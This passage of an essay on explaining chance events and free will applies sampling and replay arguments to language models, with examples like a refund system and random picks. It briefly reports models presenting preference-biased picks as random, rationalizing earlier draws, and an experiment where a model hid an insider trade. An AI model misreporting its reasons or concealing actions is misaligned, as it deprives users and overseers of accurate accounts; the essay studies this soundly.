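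The models mostly presented their picks as random. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did not show the bias at their highest reasoning setting. The ratings might reflect what a model thinks would be good for the friends. Betley and colleagues tested this and found that the models' own preferences usually explained the picks better, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to be sure.

A single pick of Mount Baldy doesn't prove the system is biased, since a fair coin would produce it half the time. The bias shows up only in the frequencies over thousands of picks. So odds can be evidence of what influences a system even when it hasn't decided on those odds. In this case, the system had agreed to different ones.

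### When the draw goes against the scores

The reverse mistake is to treat an unlikely output as what the model preferred, when the model scored a different answer higher and the random draw selected this one. Shkolnikov calls this "selection misattribution".

To demonstrate it, he gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B a twenty-line equipment log and asked yes/no questions about it, such as whether more than four entries recorded something being taken offline. He measured the scores for "Yes" and "No" before sampling. Trimming left the false answer possible to draw in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, and false answers came up even when the model had scored the true one higher. When he had an outside random selector pick between the two answers without using the scores, it returned the false one about 53% of the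 time. A reader who saw only the transcripts might conclude that the model was lying.

This seems right about the log but would be wrong about poker. If a player decides to bluff one hand in five to keep opponents guessing, each bluff is part of her decision, even though she plays most hands honestly. Nobody has a similar reason to give false answers about an equipment log one time in five. Whether an unlikely draw carries out a decision or goes against it depends on whether the odds were set for a purpose, and the models in Foster's experiments set odds for a purpose only when they had a tool.

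The top score can also mislead when several tokens lead to the same answer, much as in the example of the red and blue buses. Suppose the next token in a reply is "can't" with probability 0.40, "can" with probability 0.35 or "could" with probability 0.25, and that "can" and "could" both lead to helping. The most likely token leads to a refusal, but the model has a 0.60 chance of helping. Shkolnikov avoids this problem by comparing complete answers, but in ordinary text someone has to work out which tokens lead to the same answer.

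A more serious objection is that the draw changes what the model goes on to favour. In one of Shkolnikov's own experiments, a guessing game, sampling selected a number and the text then recorded it. The model's later answers favoured that number in about 99% of cases, and its explanations supported it too. Similarly, if the refund system draws the one-in-fifty denial, the denial becomes part of the text, and the system may then write the customer a confident letter about why the claim fails. The scores at that stage could show a clear preference for denying the refund.

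The objection shows that a preference measured partway through a task may be the result of an earlier draw. A preference that appears only after a draw cannot explain that draw. This affects the insider-trading experiment that Shkolnikov adapted, in which the original researchers sampled the trade first and then checked whether the model hid it. The customer is right that the system stands by the denial in its letter, but would be wrong to infer that the system favoured denial when it first read the claim.

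## Can a chance event be explained?

A preference that forms after a random event cannot explain it, and perhaps nothing can. Hitchcock (1999) observes in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism* that it is tempting to think nobody can explain why an outcome occurred if it had some probability of not occurring. A fair die that lands on five could have landed on two, so it is hard to see what would explain the five.

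If only outcomes that were certain to happen could be explained, science would explain very little, because nearly every event involves some chance, according to modern physics. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, gives the example of a light that goes out when someone opens the only circuit feeding it. There was a minute probability that enough nearby atoms would decay at the right moment to keep it glowing, so on this view the open circuit would not explain why the light went out. Most philosophers of science now accept that chance events can be explained, but they disagree about what such an explanation has to do.

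### Making the event probable

Carl Hempel, whose work shaped the debate, held that an explanation shows why people could have expected the event. In the simplest cases, they could have deduced it. For example, a crystal of rock salt turns a flame yellow because it is a sodium salt, and all sodium salts turn flames yellow.

Hempel thought we can explain a chance event by showing that it was very likely. Suppose John Jones takes penicillin for a streptococcus infection and recovers quickly, as almost everyone with that infection does after taking penicillin. Since there are exceptions, nobody could have deduced that Jones would recover, but for Hempel the penicillin explains his recovery because it made recovery very likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that under this requirement, the penicillin would not explain why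 Jones recovered if the probability of recovery after taking it were less than one half.

Railton objects with the example of a truly random wheel of fortune that has 99 red stops and one black stop. On Hempel's account, we can explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black. We also can't explain why it stopped at the particular place it did, because each stop has a probability of only one in a hundred. Yet the wheel can stop on red only by stopping at a particular place.

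Hempel's statistical explanations also depend on what people know. Railton imagines that 99% of people with glandular fever develop swollen glands, which on Hempel's account would explain why Jones's glands swelled. Then doctors learn that Jones has had the disease before without any swelling, and that 90% of such patients have no swelling the next time either. The swelling now looks improbable, so Hempel has to withdraw the explanation, although nothing about the illness has changed. Hempel accepted this consequence. Lewis (1986), in *Causal Explanation*, replies that ignorance can only make an explanation seem correct.

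### Making a difference to the probability

High probability isn't enough for an explanation either. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, describes a man who takes vitamin C for a cold and recovers within a week. The case fits Hempel's pattern because almost everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers within a week, but so does almost everyone who doesn't take it. In another of Salmon's examples, a man regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant.

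Salmon concluded that an event is explained by the factors that affect its probability, even if that probability remains low. One of his examples is paresis, a brain disease that develops in a small percentage of people with untreated syphilis and in no one else. Someone with untreated syphilis will probably not get paresis. But if he does, the syphilis helps to explain why, because without it he would have had no chance of getting the disease.

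To explain an event in Salmon's way, you divide the relevant cases into groups with different probabilities, and keep dividing until no further fact would change the probabilities. You then give the probability for each group and say which group this case belongs to.

Salmon illustrates this with a game that uses two biased pennies equally often. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other lands tails 90% of the time, so the overall probability of heads is 0.5. Suppose a toss comes up heads. Identifying the penny as the heads-biased one raises the probability of heads to 0.9. Identifying it as the tails-biased one lowers the probability to 0.1, but Salmon still counts this as an explanation. He then adds a fair penny to the game. Identifying that penny as the one tossed leaves the probability at 0.5, and Salmon says that even this explains the result.

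It seems strange to explain why a penny landed heads by mentioning its bias towards tails. The same bias would also have explained its landing tails. Salmon replies that an explanation is a collection of everything relevant to the event, not an argument for expecting it. Sometimes the relevant facts show that the event was unlikely.

A fact can help explain an unlikely event even if there is no better explanation to find. Salmon gives the example of an alloy of uranium and lead in which one atom decays within a particular minute. Knowing that it was a uranium atom helps explain the decay, because the lead in the alloy is stable, even though any given uranium atom is extremely unlikely to decay in that minute. According to the best physical theory, no further fact distinguishes this atom from the uranium atoms that didn't decay. Salmon uses the example to answer the suspicion that the paresis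 explanation works only because doctors may later find some feature that separates the syphilis patients who develop paresis from those who don't.

A more serious problem is that the same statistics can fit different causal accounts. Low air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm. But the same pattern of probabilities could arise if the barometer reading caused the low pressure, and the low pressure then caused the storm. Only the first account correctly explains the storm. Salmon later gave up trying to define explanation in purely statistical terms.

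### Deriving the probability from laws

Railton agrees that improbable events can have explanations, but wants an account of the mechanism that produces them. His main example is a nucleus of uranium-238 that emits an alpha particle during some short period. The explanation goes like this:

1. The particle has an energy of about 4.2 million electronvolts, and the barrier around the nucleus is 24.2 million electronvolts high. Classical physics says that the particle can never get out, but quantum theory gives it a small probability of tunnelling through.
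2. A law about all such nuclei follows from this theory. Unless outside radiation disturbs it, each has a probability of $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$ of emitting a particle within any period of length $t$, where $\lambda$ is a constant for uranium-238.
3. This was a uranium-238 nucleus, and no radiation disturbed it.
4. It therefore had that probability of emitting a particle during the period.
5. And it did emit one.

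Such a nucleus lasts 6.5 billion years on average, so the chance that it decays within a given year is about 1 in 6.5 billion. The size of this number makes no difference to the explanation, because the fourth step is a statement *about* a probability and follows with certainty from the earlier steps. Railton's account therefore avoids both of Hempel's problems. Improbable events have explanations, and whether an explanation is correct depends on the laws and the facts, regardless of what anyone knows about them.

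Railton says the fifth step is needed, even though anyone who asks why the nucleus decayed already knows that it did. Without it, we would have explained only why the nucleus had a certain chance of decaying. The step also lets us go on to explain later events, such as the mark that the particle left on a photographic plate. He adds that the five steps don't show that the decay had to happen, or that anyone could have expected it, because neither was true.

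The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the more radical possibility that quantum mechanics explains the probabilities of decays but not the individual decays. Railton's derivation, however, describes the process by which the particle escaped as well as giving a probability. But if that process explains the decay, adding that the decay occurred contributes very little to the explanation.

Railton's account also applies only where there is physical chance, since he holds that chance cannot explain something that does not happen by chance. He accepts that this may exclude dice and roulette wheels, because their results probably depend on small differences in how people throw or spin them.

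### "Why?" and "why this rather than that?"

Lewis thinks that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, which consists of its causes, their causes, and so on. The causal history of a car crash, for instance, might include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, as well as the causes of each. Chance events have causal histories too, because something can cause an event just by making it much more probable than it would otherwise have been.

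But people are also reluctant to say that anyone could explain why a chance event happened, since it seems essential to chance that one thing happens rather than another for no reason. Lewis resolves the conflict by distinguishing plain why-questions, about why something happened, from contrastive ones, about why it happened *rather than* something else. A good answer to a contrastive question has to mention a difference between what led to the actual event and what would have led to the alternative.

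Lewis went to Melbourne in 1979, rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University, which is in Melbourne, had invited him. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause of the trip, but it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford, because it would equally have been a cause of a trip to Oxford.

Suppose Railton's wheel stops on red. Who spun it and how many of the stops are red help explain why it did. But if the wheel is truly random, everything in the history of its stopping on red would also have been in the history of its stopping on black. So on Lewis's view nothing explains why it stopped on red rather than black, whatever the odds. This also matters for responsibility, because, as Elzein (2019) notes, some philosophers think people are responsible for a choice only if something explains why they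 made it rather than another.

Lewis's verdict is harder to accept for red than for black. If someone asks why the wheel stopped on red rather than black, "because 99 of the 100 stops are red" sounds like a good answer. Lewis could reply that this explains why red was much more *likely* than black, and that we confuse the two questions without noticing.

### Can the odds answer the contrastive question?

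Hitchcock calls Lewis's kind of position an untenable compromise. He argues that if philosophers allow explanations of events that were not certain to happen, they must also allow explanations of why those events happened rather than others. The position is even harder to defend if every why-question involves a contrast. According to *Explanation and determination* (2011), it is now commonly accepted that most or all explanations involve a contrast, even if nobody states it.

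Hitchcock proposes a test for the facts that bear on a contrastive question. Let $E$ be what happened, $A$ the alternative and $X$ the fact that might help to explain the difference. Then $X$ is relevant if

$$P(E \mid X \text{ and } (E \text{ or } A)) \neq P(E \mid E \text{ or } A)$$

In words, you consider only the cases where one of the two outcomes happens, and check whether $X$ changes the probability that the outcome is $E$. $X$ doesn't have to make $E$ certain. In Salmon's game with two pennies, the probability of heads is 0.5 before you know which penny the player used. Learning that it was the heads-biased one raises this to 0.9, so the bias is relevant to why the toss came up heads rather than tails.

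But the tails-biased penny also passes, because its bias changes the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.1. Sober (2020), in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, argues that a bias towards tails cannot explain why a coin landed heads *rather than tails*. Sober therefore also requires the causes in such an explanation to make the actual outcome more probable than the alternative. The heads-biased penny meets this condition, but the tails-biased penny and a fair one do not.

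Sober's position lies between Lewis's and Hitchcock's. Sober and Lewis agree that nothing about a fair coin explains why it landed heads rather than tails. They disagree about the wheel. Sober would accept its 99 red stops as an explanation of why it stopped on red rather than black. Lewis requires a contrastive explanation to cite something that would have been missing from the history of the other outcome, whereas Sober also accepts something that would have been there either way, as long as it made the actual outcome the more probable one.

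### What the throw explains and what the chance explains

Hicks and Wilson (2021), in *How chance explains*, say that when a fair die lands on five, the one-in-six chance of a five is not part of the reason why it did. In their view, the set-up (rolling a fair die) explains the outcome (its landing on five), and the chance explains *why the set-up explains the outcome*.

In an example without chance, someone steps on a tomato plant and its growth is stunted. The stepping explains the stunted growth. If you ask why the stepping explains it, the owner can point out that the branches that died are the ones the person stepped on. This second answer is about the connection between the two events. Hicks and Wilson think chances help to explain such connections.

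One of their reasons is that causal explanations link events. The roll and the landing each happened at a certain time and place, but the one-in-six chance didn't happen anywhere. They give the example of a reader finishing their paper, which would be an event, while the reader's *probably* finishing it would not be.

Another reason is that the chance depends on the set-up, since a lopsided die would have different chances. If the chance also helped to explain the five, there would be two routes from the roll to the result, one direct and one through the chance. Hicks and Wilson see no need for the second. They admit they have no decisive argument against philosophers such as Nina Emery and Bradford Skow, who think laws or chances can explain events directly. Their main complaint is that these philosophers posit more kinds of dependence than the examples require.

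Hicks and Wilson also say that the roll only partly explains the five. A full explanation would guarantee the outcome, and rolling a fair die doesn't guarantee a five. Most partial explanations can be completed. The bald tyre partly explains the crash, and an investigator can add the ice and the driver's drinking. But if the chance is basic, there is nothing to add. You could call the set-up a full explanation for that reason, and Hicks and Wilson concede that this is partly a choice of words. They prefer to reserve "full" for explanations that leave no other outcome open.

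A real die is probably different, because its chance is not basic. Hicks and Wilson discuss chances in economics and sociology that arise from ignoring the details of a deterministic process. They say that the description in terms of chance then gives a partial explanation, while the detailed description gives a full one. By the same reasoning, "She rolled a fair die" should partially explain the five, and a complete physical description of the throw should fully explain it. Railton, by contrast, gives chance no role in explaining such a result.

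Hicks and Wilson's main example of basic chance is an atom of bohrium, which has a half-life of about a minute. Suppose a laboratory isolates one, and it decays 30 seconds later. The chance that it would decay within a few hours was so close to 1 that writing it out takes dozens of nines. But Hicks and Wilson say that the way the laboratory prepared the atom explains the decay, and the chance explains why the preparation explains it. In their view, nothing explains why the atom didn't, by some fluke, last for days.

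Suppose the atom does last for days. Hicks and Wilson say that the preparation explains this too, although it made survival almost impossible. They admit that this sounds implausible, and give two replies. The first is that the preparation explains why the atom survived, but not why it survived *rather than decaying*. The second is that we are right to be surprised, but should be surprised that such an explanation turned out to hold, because before the experiment there was extremely unlikely to be any survival to explain.

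On the first reply, the roll explains why the die landed on five rather than not landing on five, but not why it landed on five rather than another number. Once someone has rolled the die, though, not landing on five just means landing on another number (unless the die ends up balanced on an edge). The difference must therefore come from the possibility that nobody rolled the die. The roll then explains the five in much the same way as buying a ticket explains winning a lottery. It explains a little, because nobody wins without a ticket, but not much, because the losers all bought tickets too.

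### Probable and improbable outcomes

Salmon thought that an improbable outcome could be explained as well as a probable one. The philosopher Michael Strevens argues from historical cases that higher probabilities explain better, but Sober agrees with a published criticism of this argument.

Sober agrees with Salmon that improbable outcomes have explanations. If two parents each carry one copy of gene A and one of gene B, their child has only a 0.25 probability of inheriting two copies of A. If the child does inherit two copies of A, the parents' genes still explain the child's. But Sober sees a clear difference when the question is contrastive, meaning that it asks why one outcome occurred rather than another.

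Suppose an urn contains 20% green balls and 80% red ones. You draw a ball at random 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and get 205 green balls and 795 red ones. On Sober's account, the contents of the urn explain why each of the 795 red draws was red rather than green. They don't explain why any of the 205 green draws was green rather than red, but they do explain why each was green rather than *purple*, since there were no purple balls in the urn. So even someone who thinks that every explanation involves a contrast can say that the urn's contents explain the green draws.

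If the process was deterministic, a complete physical account of how your hand moved and where the balls lay would explain all 1,000 results in the contrastive sense. But it might need a separate explanation for every draw, whereas a description of the urn's make-up covers them all in one sentence. Sober counts both detail and unity as virtues in an explanation, so he does not conclude that the physical account is better in every way.

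Sober's condition has a sharp cutoff at equal odds. If 51% of the balls were red, the urn would explain why a ball was red rather than green, but at 50% it would not. This seems too abrupt for such a small change. Sober suggests measuring explanatory power as the probability of the actual outcome minus that of the alternative, which makes the cutoff less important. For a red draw, the urn would have an explanatory power of only 0.02 with 51% red balls and 0.6 with 80%, while a deterministic account would have 1.

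### Three questions about a green ball

Suppose you draw a single ball from Sober's urn and it is green. Someone who asks for an explanation might want to know any of three things.

**Why was green as likely as it was?** One ball in five was green, and you drew at random. This question is about a probability, so the answer need not mention that the ball turned out to be green. Railton answers the same question about the uranium nucleus in the first four steps of his derivation. Hempel and Salmon can answer it too, by deriving a probability from more general statistical laws.

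**Why was the ball green?** An answer to this question has to explain the event itself. Hempel's account offers no explanation when the probability of green is only 20%. The other accounts discussed here allow one, although Hicks and Wilson call it partial.

**Why was it green rather than red?** If the draw was truly random, most of them say that nothing explains this. Hitchcock's test allows an answer if some fact about the draw changed the odds. For instance, you might have picked this urn instead of one with fewer green balls.

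The table shows how the accounts treat the last two questions for any chance event.

| Account | Why did it happen? | Why did it happen rather than something else? |
|---|---|---|
| Hempel | Has an answer only if the event was probable | Not considered |
| Salmon | The factors that affect its probability | No answer in cases like the green ball |
| Railton | The mechanism and its laws, plus the fact that it happened | No answer |
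| Lewis | Its causal history | No answer, whatever the odds |
| Hitchcock | Has an answer | Facts that change the odds between the two |
| Sober | Its causes, even if they made it improbable | Its causes, if they made it the more probable of the two |
| Hicks and Wilson | The set-up, partially | Often no answer, and plausibly only when its chance was high |

Whether a chance event can be explained may depend as much on the alternative it is compared with as on the account of explanation used. Suppose Jones, who has paresis, asks "Why me?" If he is comparing himself with Smith, who never had syphilis, Sober says there is a good answer, because Jones had syphilis and Smith did not. If he is asking why he got paresis rather than not getting it, Sober says syphilis does not explain that, because most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis.

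## Does chance take control away from the chooser?

Nobody blames Jones for getting paresis, but people might blame Alice for telling a lie. Some philosophers conclude that if nothing explains why she lied rather than telling the truth, she had no control over which she did, so it would be unfair to blame her.

The worry that chance takes control away from the chooser is called the luck objection. Its usual targets are libertarians about free will, who believe that we have it and that we could not have it if earlier events fixed all our choices. A quick version of the objection is that every event is either determined or random, and that nobody is responsible for what happens at random. Dennett (1978), in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want*, credits the philosopher David Wiggins with finding the flaw. If "random" just means "not determined", an undetermined choice is random by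 definition, but it could still make good sense in light of the person's reasons. We hesitate to hold people responsible for random acts because "random" also suggests that the acts were pointless.

### A thousand replays

Peter van Inwagen's version is harder to dismiss. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to lie, earlier events don't determine what she will do, and she lies. Now imagine that God resets the universe to its exact state before she decided and lets events run again, a thousand times or more. She will lie in some replays and tell the truth in others.

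In *Free Acts and Chance*, Buchak illustrates the argument with figures. Alice has lied 35 times after 100 replays, 326 times after 1,000 and 3,076 times after 10,000. Anyone watching would conclude that her share of lies is settling at about 30%, and that she has a 30% chance of lying in the next replay. The next replay is no different from the original occasion, so her actual lie looks like the result of tossing a biased coin. Van Inwagen still believes that people have free will but considers it a mystery how they could.

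The Philosophers' Magazine's *Decision Making* offers a simple model of an undetermined choice as a tiny roulette wheel in your head. Your beliefs, desires, habits and reasoning feed into the wheel, and two hundred of its thousand slots might stand for deciding on the left fork at noon. A language model's sampler works similarly, but it gives each token a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 instead of a set of slots.

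Most critics of van Inwagen accept that Alice's share of lies would settle down, but dispute what follows from it. Buchak argues instead that we have no reason to expect it to settle. A coin's results settle down because the coin has the same probability of landing heads on every toss, but van Inwagen can't assume that Alice's choice has a fixed probability, because that is what he set out to show. His argument doesn't rule out that she might lie once, tell the truth in the next 9 replays, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on. Her share of lies would then keep swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11.

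Pruss (2022), in *The replay argument against agential control*, lists three possible results: the share of replays with a given choice settles somewhere between 0 and 1, every replay goes the same way, or the share never settles. It is hard to say which of these would look like control, so replays may be a poor test of it. If Alice lied every time, people would suspect that she couldn't have done anything else, and a share that never settled would look at least as much like luck as a steady 30%.

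### Same past, different choice

Alfred Mele raises the problem with only two versions of events. In one of his stories, Bob has agreed to toss a coin at noon to start a football game, and he thinks it best to keep his word. But a gambler has offered him $50 to toss it at 12:02. Bob decides to cheat and pretends to search his pockets for the coin. If his decision was undetermined, then in another possible world with the same past and the same laws of nature, he tosses the coin on time. The two Bobs have the same character, reasons and abilities until the moment of decision, so the difference between them seems to be just luck. Mele does not conclude that Bob is blameless. He wants libertarians to work out solutions that he and others can assess, as Kearns and Mele make clear.

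Robert Kane's solution is that someone can be trying to do two things at once. In his best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She is trying to make herself stop and help, and also to make herself go on for the sake of her career. Each effort hinders the other, which makes the outcome uncertain, but whichever one succeeds, she does something she was trying to do, for reasons of her own. Kane points out that uncertainty doesn't normally excuse people who succeed. An assassin whose arm might have twitched at the wrong moment is still responsible if he hits his target.

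Michael Almeida and Mark Bernstein reply that Kane can explain why the woman stopped, but not why she stopped *rather than* going on, since her ambition would have explained the opposite choice equally well. They think that control requires an answer to the second question too, which, if Lewis is right about chance, an undetermined choice can never have. (Hitchcock would disagree.)

Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, challenges Kane's kind of solution without insisting on that requirement. In Shabo's example, Clara can accept a bet by turning a key, which lights either a red or a white lamp at random. Clearly, it isn't up to her which lamp lights. Without her knowledge, scientists have put another randomiser in her brain, which works only half the time. When it works, it scrambles her deliberation and makes her equally likely to accept or decline the bet. When it fails, she decides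 for her own reasons, which also happen to leave her equally likely to do either.

If we replayed this scene hundreds of times, Clara would accept and decline about equally often, with or without the implant's help. When the implant works, her choice is no more up to her than the colour of the lamp. Shabo finds nothing in the other replays that would make it up to her. She acts for reasons in those replays, but she has reasons on both sides, and it still has to be up to her which ones she acts on. It also isn't enough that deciding is something she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes theories on which a decision is a basic mental action that needs no cause, but Shabo would reply that someone can perform an action without controlling which action it is.

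Elzein (2018), in *The demand for contrastive explanations*, argues that people often would not have more control if their choices were determined. The discussion so far has assumed that they would. If someone tampered with Niyah's brain and forced her to choose A, that would explain why she chose A rather than B, but it wouldn't give her any control. For her to have control, the explanation has to come from her reasons, motives or character, and in a hard decision these don't clearly favour one option. Suppose you want a beer but also want to stay sober. A complete account of your brain might show that one neural pathway was bound to win, without showing that you had better reasons for the beer.

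Elzein compares this with the "random" number generators that programs use to settle conflicts, whose results are arbitrary from any point of view that matters to us. A deterministic brain might do something similar. In another example, Natalia must choose between two equally good job candidates and leans towards the one in the blue shirt because she saw something pleasant in that colour earlier that day. The shirt explains why she chose that candidate rather than the other, but it hardly gives her more control than a coin toss would.

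So if control required an explanation of this kind, nobody would be responsible for hard choices even in a deterministic world. Elzein takes this as a reason to doubt the requirement, which seems right. It also means that a chatbot whose random numbers come from a seed has no more control than one whose random numbers come from radioactive decay.

### Control as responsiveness to reasons

Many compatibilists understand control in a way that makes replays irrelevant. According to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, you control an action if it comes from a process that is your own and that responds to reasons. The process has to recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, and at least some good reasons to act differently would have led you to do so. Replays can't show whether Alice had control over her lie, because they keep her reasons the same. We should instead change her reasons,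 for example by telling her that the lie will get a friend arrested, and see whether she still tells it.

Nobody can return Alice to an earlier state, but anyone with a language model's weights can return the model to one, and researchers do this to study how models behave. If they restore both the text and the state of the random number generator, only what *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calls implementation randomness, such as rounding noise, can change the reply. If they restore only the text and draw new random numbers, about 66.5% of replays in the three-token example would begin with "I can't" at temperature 1.

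Buchak's objection doesn't apply to language models, because the program computes a definite probability before each draw. Van Inwagen's premise that the share of each outcome would settle over many replays is therefore much more plausible for language models than for people.

But we can infer less from the settled share than he supposed. It shows that the system has fixed odds in this situation and that nothing the researchers restored determines the result of a particular replay, but not whether the odds respond to reasons. A die might land on six as often as a chatbot refuses some request, but only the chatbot's odds of refusing would change if the user mentioned a plan to hurt someone.

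A model that gives an answer at a stable rate may also have an ability that appears only when the situation changes. *B-score* (2025) asked GPT-4o for a random digit. Even at the highest temperature tested, the model answered 7 about 40% of the time, when a fair selection would give 10%. When it could see its earlier answers, it switched to other digits, which reduced the bias more than raising the temperature did.

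A system can have some control over the odds without having full control over each result. A darts player who usually hits the treble twenty controls her throws, but she still sometimes misses. Similarly, the refund system has some control over its decisions but can still get a customer's claim wrong. It has more control than Clara does when the implant works, because the implant makes her choices equally likely whatever her reasons are, while a sampler follows the odds that the network computed from the request.

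### Chance first, evaluation afterwards

If decisions must involve chance, it may do less harm at one stage than at another, and Dennett looks for the best place to put it. He first considers a shopper who wants a can of tomato soup and faces several hundred identical cans. A random event in the brain could settle which can the shopper reaches for, and nobody would mind. Similar events could affect the timing and style of everything we do without making our actions unintelligible. For example, in the summer of 1974 people confidently predicted that Richard Nixon would resign, though they couldn't tell whether he would mumble. But as Dennett points out, this kind of freedom isn't worth much if it lets us choose which can to take but not whether to buy or steal it.

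The end of deliberation is an even worse place for chance. Dennett says it would be "insane" to hope that, once someone had worked out the best thing to do, chance would "flip the coin before action". His two-stage proposal therefore puts chance at the beginning. A partly random process brings considerations to mind, and the person then rejects the irrelevant ones, weighs the rest and decides.

His example is a graduate student choosing between jobs at Swarthmore and the University of Chicago. She thinks of six considerations and accepts Swarthmore based on them. After phoning to accept, she thinks of a seventh, which would have made her choose Chicago. If it was undetermined whether she would think of it in time, nobody could have predicted her decision, even with complete knowledge of her beliefs and preferences. But either decision would have made sense, because she would have had an argument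 for it.

Dennett sees several advantages in this. The student weighs the considerations herself. Her upbringing can make some considerations more likely to occur to her without determining which ones do. She also decides when to stop thinking, knowing that she may have missed something, and she accepts responsibility for the result.

The proposal doesn't get rid of luck, since it was bad luck that the seventh consideration came too late. Elzein notes that few incompatibilists adopt it, because they typically want the choice to be open at the moment of choosing. Dennett admits that the proposal doesn't need real indeterminism, because a deterministic generator with no visible pattern would work just as well.

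That admission makes Dennett's idea about people easy to extend to language models. Chance plays a different part depending on whether a model answers with a single token or writes out its reasoning first, as the models in *Do Language Models Mix?* did when Foster turned reasoning on.

| | The student | A model that answers in one token | A model that reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| What chance affects | Which considerations occur to her | Which answer comes out | Which considerations appear in its text, and the answer |
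| What evaluation follows | She weighs the considerations | None | Later steps can take up or reject what it has written |
| What settles the answer | Her judgement | A random draw | A random draw, often with very lopsided odds |

A model that answers in one token follows the order that Dennett calls insane. The network scores the options, then a random draw picks one, and no later step can correct it. In a long chain of reasoning, a draw might lead the refund system to write that the parcel may have arrived late. The network's next scores then take this possibility into account, so the system can check the delivery date and drop the idea if it is wrong. The final answer is still drawn at random, but by then one option may be so probable that the draw hardly matters, as when Gemma and Qwen reasoned about which letter to choose for Foster.

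Many draws affect only the wording, like the choice between soup cans, and supply no consideration. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that some tokens have no meaning by themselves. A more serious problem is that later steps may build on whatever was drawn earlier without evaluating it, as in Shkolnikov's guessing game. A refund system that defended the first idea it wrote down would be rationalizing rather than deliberating. Written reasoning allows a model to evaluate a draw afterwards but doesn't guarantee that it will.

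Engineers already use chance to generate candidate answers. In a method called self-consistency, a program samples several chains of reasoning about the same problem and takes the most common answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites large gains from this method on mathematics tests. Without randomness, the chains would all be the same, so taking a vote would add nothing. The method resembles Dennett's first stage more than his second, because it counts answers without weighing the arguments for each.

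### Can randomness make a machine freer?

Some researchers give chance a larger role than the views discussed so far, which treat it as, at most, a useful aid to the chooser. *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2011) accepts that "random action is not the same as free action", but proposes machines that combine randomness with memories of past experience and simulations of possible futures. Like Dennett's account, it makes chance useful by combining it with something that isn't random.

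Calude and Poznanović argue in *Free Will and Randomness* (2014) that using a random generator need not make anyone less free. By their definition, you act freely if at least two options are really possible and you have full control over which one you take. They consider an agent who must choose 0 or 1 and has a generator that produces either number. The agent can ignore the result or treat it as advice, and in both cases still makes the decision. The agent can also let the generator decide, or let the generator determine whether it will decide. This may mean giving up some freedom, but no more than asking another person to decide would. On this view, Elster's divorcing couple lose no more control by tossing a coin for custody than they would by asking a friend to decide.

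That is a good answer to the claim that randomness always removes control, but it assumes an agent who can choose whether to use the generator. A model with a random-number tool is in roughly that position. GPT-5.5, for example, often kept control of the result by reinterpreting the digits of its clock. The network can't choose whether to use its own sampler, because engineers have set up the system to pass every token through it.

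The definition also struggles to exclude dice. Calude and Poznanović don't require an agent to be conscious, and they say that a particle "chooses" its location when a physicist measures it. They can exclude an ordinary die because physics fixes how it lands, which leaves only one real possibility. But the same reason would exclude a chatbot with a seeded generator, and it wouldn't exclude an electronic die that runs on radioactive decay. To exclude the electronic die, they would have to say that it lacks control, but they don't explain what control consists of, and they say that the details of how an agent chooses are irrelevant. Defining control as responsiveness to reasons would exclude both dice, but then randomness would no longer be what separates agents from dice.

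Karelin and colleagues see value in unrepeatability itself. They draw on the idea that things matter to living beings partly because living beings can die. A program that someone can restore and rerun exactly has nothing comparable to lose. A run that rounding noise makes unrepeatable is, in a loose sense, "mortal". They also worry that if everything is fixed in advance, meaning has no room to make a difference. That worry seems misplaced, because a chess program's evaluation of a position makes a difference to its move even when the program is deterministic.

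One proposed test for when a machine begins to show lifelike autonomy requires its behaviour to be coherent, to adapt to its context, and to be unpredictable in a way that nobody can remove without affecting what the machine does. A calculator fails because it is predictable, and a die fails because it doesn't adapt to anything, even if radioactive decay determines how it lands. The test therefore handles dice better than Calude and Poznanović's definition does.

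A language model adapts to its context, but its unpredictability seems to be removable. With a fixed seed and Thinking Machines Lab's fix for rounding noise, a repeated conversation should be as coherent and responsive to the user as the first. Some methods, such as self-consistency, need variety, but a seeded generator provides that too. By Karelin and colleagues' standard, unrepeatability therefore contributes nothing constructive to such a system. It doesn't obviously make a conversation mortal either, since the company can save the transcript and the user can resume the conversation later.

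## Explaining a single output of a model

A saved transcript also lets people investigate a single output. Suppose the refund system denies a customer's claim and she asks why. An engineer can restore the text the system received and run the model again, perhaps with something changed. There are several ways to do this, each suited to a different question.

### How likely was it?

The engineer's simplest method is to rerun the model from exactly the same text, with the same settings and fresh random numbers, and count how often it denies the claim.

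Suppose the model produces a denial in 3 of 20 reruns. The best estimate of the denial rate is 15%, but 20 reruns leave a lot of uncertainty. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, here roughly 3% to 38%. The ends of the interval are the rates at which the result would start to look surprising. If the true rate were 3.2%, 20 reruns would produce three or more denials only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 37.9%, they would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. With 30 denials in 200 reruns, the estimate would still be 15%, but the interval would shrink to about 10% to 21%.

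Three occurrences in 20 samples are enough to rule out a rate of one in a thousand, but not to distinguish a rate of one in ten from one in three.

Rare outputs take far more reruns to reproduce. In the original refund example, the probability of a denial was 0.019. Twenty reruns would produce no denials 68% of the time, and the engineer would need 157 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Failing to reproduce a strange answer in a few attempts therefore doesn't show that the customer made it up.

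The engineer should leave the original denial out of the count, because it prompted the investigation. A chatbot that gives a hundred million answers a day will give about a hundred one-in-a-million answers, and those are the ones people post online.

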